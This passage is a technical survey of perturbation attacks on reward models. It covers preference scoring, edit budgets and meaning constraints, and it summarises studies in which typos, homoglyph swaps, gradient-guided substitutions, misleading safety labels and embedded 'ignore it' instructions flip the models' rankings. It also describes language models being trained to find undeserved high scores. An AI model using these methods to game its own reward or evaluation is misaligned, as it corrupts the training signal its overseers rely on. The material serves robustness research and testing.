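# Edit Limits and Meaning Checks in Perturbation Attacks on Reward Models

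## Reward models and the idea of a bounded perturbation

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates, as a single number, how highly people would rate a response to a prompt. Companies that build language models use these numbers in place of human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. A perturbation attack tests a reward model by slightly changing a response and checking its new score. If the score or ranking changes but the quality of the response does not, the reward model is brittle. The test therefore depends on a rule about which changes count as slight or harmless, and researchers took most of their rules from earlier work on a different kind of model.

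### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one of which people judged better (the chosen response) than the other (the rejected response). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response recommends a polite apology with an explanation. The rejected response recommends saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it.

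Real preference datasets take more labour to build. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators rated each pair of responses on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

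A reward model is usually a language model with a layer that outputs a single number in place of the part that predicts the next word, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Generative reward models instead write a critique before giving a score. Wang and colleagues found theirs more accurate, but each scoring takes over a hundred times as much computation, which makes such models awkward to use in training.

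What ties the number to the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The formula follows from a simple model of the annotator set out by Zeng and colleagues. The annotator perceives the reward of each response plus some random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, the probability of picking a response is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in rewards.

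Training adjusts the model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

Only the gap between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted preference. A raw change in score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the original gap. Suppose an edit raises the rejected response's score by 0.5. If the chosen response was ahead by 0.4, the ranking reverses, which is called a flip. If it was ahead by 4, the predicted preference for it drops only from about 98% to about 97%.

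The formula also doesn't specify why people preferred one response over another. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotators were using. If they marked down awkward prose, an accurate reward model will also give it a lower score, which is harmless in training but causes some trouble in testing.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-n selection: a language model writes n responses, and the reward model's top scorer goes to the user. The heavier use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. As Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write it, the language model π maximises

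$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big),$$

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model π<sub>SFT</sub> that training started from, and β sets its weight. The effect can be large. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in this way against one of their reward models, and its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, went from 62.4 to 87.0.

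RLHF pushes the language model towards any text that the reward model scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) therefore treats the language model as an adversary. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model specifically to find text that gets high scores it doesn't deserve. One leading reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and another to responses with no punctuation.

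Those responses only had to be bad and score well. A bounded perturbation attack instead starts from an ordinary response and makes limited changes to it.

### The attack stated formally

Take a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Let $S(y)$ be the set of all texts that an attacker can reach from $y$ by the allowed kind of edit and that also pass every test $C_1, \dots, C_m$ in the constraint. An attacker who wants to raise the score looks for

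$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y' \in S(y)} r(x, y').$$

An attacker who wants to lower the score of a good response looks for the minimum instead. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) defines the set $S$ in this form for attacks on classifiers, and the same definition applies to reward models.

The definition has three parts that a researcher can set separately. The kind of edit defines what a single step may do, such as replace a word with a synonym or drop a letter. The constraint determines which of the resulting texts are allowed. The search is the procedure for finding a high-scoring text among them. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library for such attacks, uses the same three parts and adds a fourth, the goal, which for a reward model is a higher score, a lower score or a flip.

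A search is necessary because the set is enormous. Consider this answer to a question about boiling water:

> Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain.

It has 17 words. If each word had five possible substitutes, the formula from Yoo and colleagues would give $(5+1)^{17}-1$ edited versions, or about 17 trillion. Allowing at most two words to change cuts this to 3,485, few enough to score one by one. Real responses run to hundreds of words, and even a tight constraint leaves too many versions to try them all, so attackers use shortcuts. A greedy search makes the single best replacement, then looks for the next. A beam search keeps several partly edited versions at each step. Tamber and colleagues kept 16, tested 256 candidates at each step and allowed 512 steps, so they could test up to about 131,000 variants of one response.

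That last figure measures search effort, which is easy to confuse with the size of the change. An attacker can try 131,000 candidates and end up with a text one word away from the original. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set separate limits on the two when they compared defences for text classifiers in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. For news items averaging 44 words, they let an attacker change at most 30% of the words, which is an edit budget, and required the new text to have a minimum similarity in meaning to the original. They also capped the attacker's queries to the model at 50 per word of the text, or 2,200 for an average item. Yoo and colleagues complain that earlier work often changed the search and the constraint together, so nobody could tell whether a higher success rate came from a better search or from looser rules.

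### Where the constraints came from

The idea of a small perturbation comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change many pixels by an amount no viewer will see. In text, a reader can see every changed word. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, instead used edits that a reader might notice but that would not change the right answer. They attacked two classifiers, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one for textual entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their attack replaced words with near-synonyms and could change at most 20% of the words in a review and 25% in an entailment example.

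In one review, the attack changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and "kids" to "youngsters", and made other similar swaps. The classifier had labeled the original negative with 78% confidence, but it labeled the edited version positive with about 60% confidence. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of edited texts, and their answers matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also rated how much the edited texts differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. They could tell the texts apart, but this was acceptable because the edits only had to preserve the sentiment for human readers.

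Later attacks kept this assumption and made the constraints around it stricter. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wanted edited texts to keep the same meaning, read naturally and get the same label from a human. Their formal condition requires only that the classifier's prediction change and that an automatic similarity score between the two texts stay above a threshold. Yoo and colleagues explicitly assume that the edited text has the same true label as the original. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes the assumption in its notation by giving the edited text the original's label.

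*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorted the competing rules into four families and illustrated each with the same line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics.** The meaning must stay the same, so "summer's" may not become "winter's".
- **Grammaticality.** The edit must not introduce grammatical errors, so "compare" may not become "compares".
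- **Overlap.** The new text must share most of its characters with the old one, usually within a maximum edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate them. A version full of stray symbols and doubled letters fails.
- **Non-suspicion.** A reader must not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but nobody would believe Shakespeare wrote it.

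An attacker's purpose determines which of these they need. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs good grammar, but someone distributing an illegal copy of a book can let the text look altered because the readers know why it was changed.

Tests of a classifier rely mostly on the semantics family to keep the correct output unchanged. Morris and colleagues hold that preserving meaning normally preserves the correct output, although their human raters found that existing filters let through many changes of meaning. They allow for exceptions and give one example. If the task is to say whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

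### Preserving a label and preserving quality

Scoring the quality of a response is one of those exceptions, because wording is part of what the score measures. The sentence about boiling water shows how quickly the old rules fail when the model is a reward model scoring the answer rather than a classifier sorting texts by topic.

| Edit | Characters changed | Correct topic label | Quality of the answer |
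|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap: "boils" becomes "seethes" | 6 | Science, as before | Still true, but clumsy |
| Typo: "mountain" becomes "mountan" | 1 | Science, as before | Still true, with a blemish |
| Changed fact: "100" becomes "200" | 1 | Science, as before | Wrong |

All three edits are fair tests of the topic classifier, but none is a clean test of the reward model, because each may change the score the response deserves. The changed fact should lower the score a great deal, and a reward model that ignored it would be useless. The synonym should probably lower it somewhat, and the typo may or may not, depending on the annotators' instructions. A limit of one word allows all three edits. A limit of one character allows the typo and the false temperature but excludes the synonym, which is nearly the opposite of what a tester would want.

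Wang and colleagues instructed annotators to consider style when judging responses. Their guidelines include a box to tick for awkward phrasing or formatting problems, alongside one for incorrect information. For code, annotators had to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed an established style. Removing a program's comments therefore makes it a worse response by these standards, even though it runs exactly as before.

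Researchers disagree about what a change in score means. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), which presents a reward model for writing quality, reports that minor edits produced small but significant changes in score, and treats this sensitivity as a strength. A tester who assumed that minor edits are harmless would have called the same result brittleness. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in subject matter. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models, which score the steps of a worked solution, in mathematics, where quality depends almost entirely on correctness. Rephrasing changed the average score of two such models by only 0.01 and 0.02, while altering the numbers lowered it by 0.85 and 0.45. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for. In an essay or a letter, wording and substance cannot be separated so clearly.

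Reward models may also rely on the features that small edits disturb. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that reward models with 95% accuracy on a standard benchmark fell to 52.7%, barely better than chance, on pairs of creative texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. The two sets of pairs differ in other ways too, so the matching may not explain the whole drop. But if grammar is one of the main features a model has learned to reward, an edit that damages the grammar will change the score, and that change may be appropriate.

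One alternative is to stop requiring equal scores. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, concede that an edit can keep the meaning and still justify a lower score. For example, putting quotation marks around a response is poor style. They therefore apply the same kind of change to both responses in a pair, reasoning that the damage is equal, and check whether the reward model still prefers the same one. Bukharin and colleagues also drop the assumption that quality stayed the same. In their definition, an attack succeeds only if the reward model ranks one response above another while a "gold" judgement of true quality ranks them the other way. A typo that made a response worse and lowered its score would not count. This definition requires a reference judgement for each pair. Bukharin and colleagues got theirs from human annotators and two large language models, which did not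 always agree.

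## Choosing which response to edit and what must stay true

A tester with a preference pair can edit the chosen response, the rejected response or both. This choice comes before setting an edit budget or meaning filter because it determines what those rules must ensure. Small edits usually leave a text as good as before or slightly worse. Making the rejected response slightly worse is harmless to the test, but doing the same to the chosen response can invalidate the test.

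### Three conditions on one pair

Let $q(x,y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, as a careful human judge would rate it, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score. The chosen response $y_w$ is better than the rejected response $y_l$, so $q(x,y_w) > q(x,y_l)$. A tilde marks an edited response.

Suppose the tester edits the chosen response and its score drops. The drop is a mistake only if quality has not fallen:

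$$q(x,\tilde y_w) \ge q(x,y_w).$$

Suppose instead that the tester edits the rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. That ranking is a mistake as long as the edited text is still the worse of the two:

$$q(x,\tilde y_l) < q(x,y_w).$$

The rejected response may become far worse, or even somewhat better, provided it doesn't catch up. When the tester edits both responses, their order has to survive:

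$$q(x,\tilde y_w) > q(x,\tilde y_l).$$

One pair used by Wu and colleagues illustrates the difference. The prompt, which stays the same throughout, asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected response, "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins.", names three. Suppose a judge would give them 8 and 5 out of 10. These scores and the quality figures below are invented.

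| Edited text | Quality after the edit | What must be true | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "Shark and dolphin." | 8 | At least 8 | Yes |
| Chosen: "Dolphin anw shark." | 7 | At least 8 | No |
| Rejected: "Common pcean animals include syarks, whales, and dolphins." | 4 | Below 8 | Yes |
| Rejected: "Common ocean animals include sharks and dolphins." | 8 | Below 8 | No |
| Both: "Dolphin anw shark." and "Common pcean animals include syarks, whales, and dolphins." | 7 and 4 | Chosen still ahead | Yes |
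| Both: "Dolphin and." and "Common animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." | 2 and 4 | Chosen still ahead | No |

The misspelt "Dolphin anw shark." fails when it is the only edit, because the typo loses it a point. It passes when the rejected response also has typos, because the chosen response is still clearly ahead. Deleting "whales" removes the only fault in the rejected response, which then names two animals as the prompt asked. A reward model would be right to raise that response's score, even though a one-word edit would fit almost any edit budget. The last row shows how random deletion can ruin a short answer. Two of the three words in "Dolphin and shark." are the animals, so deleting one word at random ruins the answer two times in three.

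A tester who counted only flips could relax the condition on the chosen response and allow some loss of quality. "Dolphin anw shark." is worth 7, which is still better than a response worth 5, so a reward model that ranked it lower would be wrong. But the tester would then have to know that the typo lowered the quality by less than the gap between the two responses, and many preference labels record only which response is better. Requiring no loss of quality avoids that measurement but rules out most edits.

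Attacks that lower scores also expose different failures from attacks that raise them. If a reward model gives good responses low scores for trivial reasons, best-of-n selection will discard some of them. A reward model that scores bad responses too highly is more dangerous in RLHF.

### Attacking the pair from both ends

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an early set of attacks on reward models, as a preliminary addition to its study of a different kind of consistency. The five attacks come from work on text classifiers. VIPER swaps letters for similar-looking characters, and DeepWordBug introduces small misspellings. The other three replace words with near-synonyms. PWWS starts with the words that most affect the model's output, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues recombines successful edits over many generations,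 and TextFooler is the attack that Jin and colleagues ran on BERT.

In Shen and colleagues' description, an attack has two aims: to make the reward model prefer the wrong response, and to keep the meaning close to the original. They also wrote a simpler attack of their own, the Vanilla Attack, which works as follows:

1. Score the chosen and the rejected response.
2. Make a new version of each with a tool that alters words, and score the new versions.
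3. If the new chosen version scores lower than the current one, keep it. If the new rejected version scores higher than the current one, keep it.
4. If the new chosen version scores below the new rejected version, stop and report success. Otherwise go back to step 2, for at most as many rounds as the length of the longer response.

The algorithm bases every decision here on the reward model's score. It has no similarity threshold or edit budget, so it doesn't enforce the aim of keeping the meaning close. Suppose the tool interprets "shark" as a swindler and returns "hustler". The response becomes "Dolphin and hustler.", which answers only half the question. A good reward model gives it a lower score, and the attack keeps the edit because the score fell.

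This selection favours bad edits. If the reward model is reasonably accurate, edits that lower the chosen response's score will tend to damage it, and edits that raise the rejected response's score will tend to improve it. The attack therefore brings the two responses closer in true quality, and this effect is stronger with a better reward model. In some of the flips it finds, the true order of the pair will have changed and the reward model will have ranked it correctly. Those flips would not count under the "gold" judgement that Bukharin and colleagues require.

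Shen and colleagues attacked reward models built on GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), GPT-J (6 billion), and LLaMA (7 billion). The pairs came from StackExchange answers, machine translations, summaries, and paraphrases of tweets. After each round of edits, they measured the share of pairs that the model still ranked correctly. This share fell as the edits accumulated, for every model and source.

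It is hard to say how much of that fall was error. In the main part of the study, a LLaMA-7B reward model ranked only about 76% of unedited pairs correctly on average, and 67% of those from StackExchange. This suggests that many of the score gaps were narrow, so a small but real loss of quality can close them.

### Making the same change to both responses

reWordBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built, needs only the order to survive. They began with RewardBench, a standard benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and wrote 28 transformations of it. Twenty of these change both responses, usually along with the prompt, and the other eight change only the prompt.

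The transformations fall into three groups. Controlled ones follow a fixed template, such as adding ten quotation marks at each end of a text or putting spaces around the punctuation. Naturalistic ones imitate noise from ordinary use, including typos, machine paraphrases and text passed through speech recognition. Targeted ones apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts. None of them involves a search against a particular model. Every reward model is tested on the same edited texts, so the process cannot select for harmful edits as the Vanilla Attack does.

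In December 2024, Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Seven output a score and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are generative models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that choose between two responses placed in one prompt. The table gives the smallest and largest drops in accuracy across the ten models, in percentage points. A negative number means accuracy rose.

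| Transformation | What it changes | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks at each end | Prompt and both responses | −4 to 2 |
| One word deleted at random | Prompt and both responses | −1 to 4 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | Prompt and both responses | −6 to 17 |
| Chosen response pasted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt only | 3 to 43 |
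| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter 13 places, with an explanation of the code | Prompt only | 5 to 64 |

The most convincing results come from changes that cannot have affected quality. One transformation puts the chosen response before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, which leaves the task and both responses unchanged. The accuracy of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B still fell from 87% to 44%, worse than guessing. Another transformation replaces letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". GRM-Llama3-8B fell from 90% to 51% on this test, and a generative model with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 59%.

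For typos and deletions, the argument depends on the edits damaging both responses equally on average. In the ocean example, random typos hit one of three words in the chosen response and two of eight in the rejected one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the naturalistic transformations don't always preserve meaning. For three of these transformations, including word deletion, they discard any result whose sentence-encoder similarity to the original is below 0.7 and try again.

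Altering both responses can't be defended on the grounds that it damages them equally if each response receives a different change. Of the twenty transformations that alter both responses, seventeen make the same kind of change to each. The other three, all for code or mathematics, make different kinds of changes, and they produced some of the largest falls in accuracy.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) presents attacks that rely on editing the chosen and rejected responses differently. Its definition of a permitted edit explicitly requires that both responses keep their substantive content and that people prefer the same response before and after the edit. One attack appends to the chosen response a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and to the rejected response an assurance that it is helpful and safe.

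In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The chosen answer is August 2, 1776, and the rejected answer is July 4. With the labels attached, the reward model scored July 4 higher. A judge who knows the date would still choose August 2, so the flip looks like a real mistake on this pair. A flip is weaker evidence of a mistake on questions of advice or opinion, where labeling a response as misleading makes the response itself worse.

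Another attack in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* finds the words that most affect each score and has GPT-4o rewrite the text at those points, repeating this until the ranking flips. In one pair, a user says they feel better when drunk. The chosen response first began by observing that alcohol seems to be a way of calming down, but the rewrite begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". This is more flippant toward someone who may have a drinking problem, so it is doubtful that the response is as good as before. But it still suggests deep breathing and mindfulness, which the rejected response does not, so it is probably still the better of the two.

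### Flips that a change in accuracy conceals

Wu and colleagues ask for rankings to stay the same after a transformation, but they report the drop in accuracy, which doesn't show how many rankings changed. If a transformation reverses 50 correct rankings and 50 wrong ones, 100 rankings have changed but accuracy is the same.

*perturber* (2026), which presents a software tool for making meaning-preserving edits, describes a question-answering example in which one type of edit had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy but changed about fifty of each model's answers. In the reWordBench results, appending empty phrases such as "and true is true" to the texts raised the accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 71% to 83%. For accuracy to rise that far, the model's ranking must have changed on at least one pair in nine. Those changes are failures if rankings are supposed to stay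 the same, even though the result looks good in a table of accuracy losses.

Counting flips in both directions would solve this problem, but it would still ignore score changes that don't flip the ranking. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the predicted preference for the chosen response, $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, before and after an edit to the prompt or the responses. If an edit narrows the score gap from 3 to 0.4, the ranking stays the same but the predicted preference drops from about 95% to 60%.

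For each pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the preference before the edit minus the preference after it. Zang and colleagues divide the mean of these differences by their standard deviation, which gives an effect size:

$$\hat e = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta)}.$$

They then estimate how likely a drop this large would be if each difference were equally likely to be negative or positive. A reward model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the tester has set. They repeat this for ten kinds of edit and correct for the number of tests.

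The method can detect a weakness before it produces flips, but it also needs a stronger guarantee about the edits. It is no longer enough for the order to survive. The gap in true quality must not shrink:

$$q(\tilde x,\tilde y_w) - q(\tilde x,\tilde y_l) \ge q(x,y_w) - q(x,y_l).$$

If heavy typos reduce the two ocean answers from 8 and 5 to 3 and 2, the chosen response is still better, but human judges would disagree about it more often. A reward model that became less certain would correctly reflect that disagreement. Averaging in the effect size also brings back the earlier problem, because large rises on some pairs can cancel large falls on others.

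### Raising rejected responses

Tamber and colleagues edited only the rejected response in their perturbation attacks on reward models. They took prompts from RewardBench 2 that have one chosen and three rejected responses, removed every prompt on which any model in the study already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, and sampled 100 of the rest. Each attack was tried on the resulting 300 rejected responses. It succeeded on a response if the edited version outscored the chosen one.

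The attacks used three kinds of edit. String edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words. Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's parameters to predict which replacement tokens will raise the score, so the attacker needs full access to the model. Masked-language-model swaps use a separate model to predict which words could fill a gap, which tends to give more natural replacements. All three used the beam search of up to 512 steps described earlier.

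The target was a reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, without any defence against attacks. It appears in the first row of the table, above three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of strong public reward models. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the mean number of steps in brackets.

| Reward model | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps |
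|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 3B | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

The average step counts include attacks that had not succeeded by the limit, each counted as 512 steps. Without these failures, the averages for the base model are roughly 68, 73 and 45 steps. When they succeeded, string edits took slightly fewer steps than gradient-guided swaps, although their published average is higher. Failures raise the string-edit average more for the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, where more than 40% of string attacks failed.

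Many of the successful texts are unreadable, which would disqualify them in most tests of a classifier. In one example, the prompt asks how to build a program that generates racial slurs. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one gives an eight-step guide. Tamber and colleagues edited the guide from the sixth step onwards until it outscored the refusal. With string edits, this took 4,295 changes, far beyond the limit in the main experiment, and left broken words and stray symbols. The test is still valid because the first five steps are as harmful as before and the rest is noise, so no sensible judge would prefer the edited guide to the refusal. A meaning filter would have excluded this example without making the test more valid.

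The fluent edits are harder to judge. With masked-language-model swaps, the same guide needed 195 changes and stayed much closer to English, but its content also became more like the refusal. Its new ending warns that sharing such material is dangerous and that generating racist content is illegal. The refusal is still better because the harmful steps remain, but the edited guide may have deserved part of its higher score.

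For a factual question, a single word swap can make the rejected response correct. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a pair that asks which US state produces the most peaches, where the chosen response says California and the rejected one says Georgia. A masked language model looking for replacements for "Georgia" could well propose "California". An accurate reward model would give that version a high score, and the beam search keeps the highest-scoring versions. The attack might then count as a success because the rejected response had become correct. RewardBench 2 includes factual and mathematical questions, so such repairs are possible in these results.

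Tamber and colleagues count every case in which an edited rejected response outscores the chosen one as a failure of the reward model, because a rejected response is unwanted by definition. They are more cautious about a separate test, in which they made one edit to a rejected response and counted any rise above its original score. They note that many of the failures under masked-language-model swaps may be replacements that suit the context, in which case a small rise in score would mean little. That test needs a stricter condition than the main experiment, because the edit must not improve the response at all. In the main experiment, an improvement matters only if it makes the rejected response as good as the chosen one.

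The 99.3% success rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of true mistakes. The 93.3% rate for string edits is more reliable because scrambling characters and words rarely improves an answer.

### Whether larger reward models hold up better

Shen and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent under attack. LLaMA-7B did best, followed by GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and the smallest GPT-2. They considered this natural, since a larger model should have a better grasp of the many ways to phrase the same thing.

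The Skywork results show no such trend. The model with 3 billion parameters was the hardest to fool with all three kinds of edit. The 8-billion model was about as easy to fool as the 1-billion model, and gradient-guided swaps fooled it in fewer steps. Tamber and colleagues also inserted unrelated sentences into chosen responses and counted any increase in score as a failure. The failure rate was 0.46% at 1 billion parameters, 0.56% at 3 billion and 2.01% at 8 billion. Wu and colleagues report similar losses of accuracy in their smaller and larger models.

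The findings don't strictly conflict. Shen and colleagues compared models spanning a seventyfold range of sizes, which could reveal a trend that an eightfold range would hide. But those models also differ in age and training text, and the larger ones were newer, so size may not be the cause. The attacks also differed, because Shen and colleagues altered chosen responses as well as rejected ones and used a much smaller search in the Vanilla Attack. The Skywork models allow a cleaner comparison because they all come from the Llama 3 family and share a training set of 26 million preference pairs. However, there are only three, and the strong result at 3 billion parameters could be an accident of one training run.

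## Limiting edits by characters, tokens or words

The most direct constraint is an edit budget, which sets a maximum number of changes between the original response and the edited one. A tester counts the changes and rejects any edit that exceeds the maximum. Counting is quick and anyone can repeat it, because it requires no judgement about meaning. But the tester has to pick a unit, and a limit of five allows a different amount of change depending on whether it counts characters, tokens or words.

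### Counting edits

The usual count in characters is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of string $b$. Turning $i$ characters into an empty string takes $i$ deletions, so $D(i,0)=i$, and in the same way $D(0,j)=j$. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

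$$D(i,j)=\begin{cases}D(i-1,j-1) & \text{if } a_i=b_j,\\[2pt] 1+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The three options in the minimum delete $a_i$, insert $b_j$, or substitute one for the other.

One typo in reWordBench changes "that" to "taht". The table has the original word down the side and the typo along the top.

| | (empty) | t | a | h | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
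| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **t** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **h** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **a** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **t** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The letters in row "h" and column "a" differ, so the value of that cell is 1, one more than the smallest of the cells above (1), to the left (1) and diagonally above left (0). The bottom right cell gives the distance, 2. Swapping two neighbouring letters is a single typing mistake, but the Levenshtein distance counts it as two edits. Some variants count it as one, so an edit budget is ambiguous unless the tester names the variant.

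The word-substitution rate is the number of replaced words divided by the number of words in the original. Alzantot and colleagues limited it to 20% for film reviews. The rate doesn't count added or deleted words, so rules that use it usually forbid both.

A token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model reads, which may be whole words or fragments. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) define one edit as the insertion, deletion or substitution of a single token. They count tokens with the attacker's tokenizer, which splits text at spaces, so their tokens are really words. The classifier they defend uses a separate tokenizer. Most other work uses "token" for the model's own units, which gives different counts. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". The tokenizer of one model, mBERT, keeps "doctor" whole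 but splits the typo into "doc" and "tro". The typo therefore counts as one edit in words, two in characters and two in mBERT's tokens.

### Small edits that do harm and large ones that don't

In one geometry problem in reWordBench, the chosen response correctly answers 76 degrees and the rejected one answers 90. Changing two characters in the chosen response would give it the same wrong answer. The table compares this edit with some others, the last two of which are invented.

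| Edit | Characters | Words | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "76 degrees" becomes "90 degrees" | 2 | 1 | A right answer becomes wrong |
| "Dolphin and shark." becomes "Shark and dolphin." | 14 | 2 of 3 | None |
| "Do not mix bleach and ammonia." loses "not" | 4 | 1 | Safe advice becomes dangerous |
| `total - discount` becomes `total + discount` | 1 | 1 | The program overcharges |

No limit on characters or words allows the harmless reordering without also allowing every harmful edit in the table. A one-word limit allows all the harmful edits and excludes the harmless one. A rule that allows only substitutions would keep "not" in place, but it would still let an attacker turn "never" into "always".

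Morris and colleagues consider a maximum edit distance useful when an attacker is willing to introduce misspellings. The limit helps keep words recognisable, since readers can usually recognise a word with one wrong letter but often not one with five. It works poorly for synonym substitutions, because a good synonym may share no letters with the word it replaces.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect on a model. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replaced tokens in ordinary text and measured how much this disrupted six small language models. In all six, replacements chosen with the model's gradients to be the most disruptive did more damage than the same number of random tokens at the same positions.

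### Budgets that grow with the response

Many testers state the budget as a percentage. Ten per cent of a 12-word answer is one word, after rounding down, and ten per cent of a 300-word answer is thirty. To see what this does, suppose every word has ten possible substitutes. The number of edited versions of an $n$-word response with at most $k$ changed words is

$$N(n,k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\binom{n}{i}10^{i}.$$

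| Budget | 12-word answer | 300-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 120 | 3,000 |
| 10% of the words | 120 | about 10<sup>71</sup> |
| Thirty words | about 3.1 trillion | about 10<sup>71</sup> |

Under the percentage budget, an attacker can search far more versions of the long answer than of the short one. Even if a reward model reacted equally to any single substitution, the long answer would look more brittle, because thirty small effects can add up. A fixed limit of thirty words has the opposite problem, because it lets the attacker replace every word of the short answer.

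A one-edit limit is also harsher on short texts because each word or character carries more of the meaning. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, ran small classifiers on every text within one character of the original. The news items that the classifier got right in every version averaged 248 characters, and the rest averaged 221. For sentences from film reviews, the averages were 110 and 93. Longer texts did better even though they have more one-character variants. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character is less likely to change the meaning of a longer text.

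The number of variants also depends on which edits the tester allows. Earlier work that allowed only replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key had at most 722 one-character variants of a news item. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any insertion, deletion or substitution and had up to 85,686. A report that gives the budget only as "one character" could mean either set of edits.

These effects matter little when a tester runs several reward models on the same texts, because the edit budget is the same for every model, but they matter a great deal when the tester compares, for example, short factual answers with long essays. They can also distort a single preference pair. "Dolphin and shark." has three words and the rejected response has eight, so a 10% limit is less than one word for both. If the tester rounds down, neither response can be edited. If the tester rounds up, one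 word can be edited in each, which is a third of one response and an eighth of the other.

### When the units disagree

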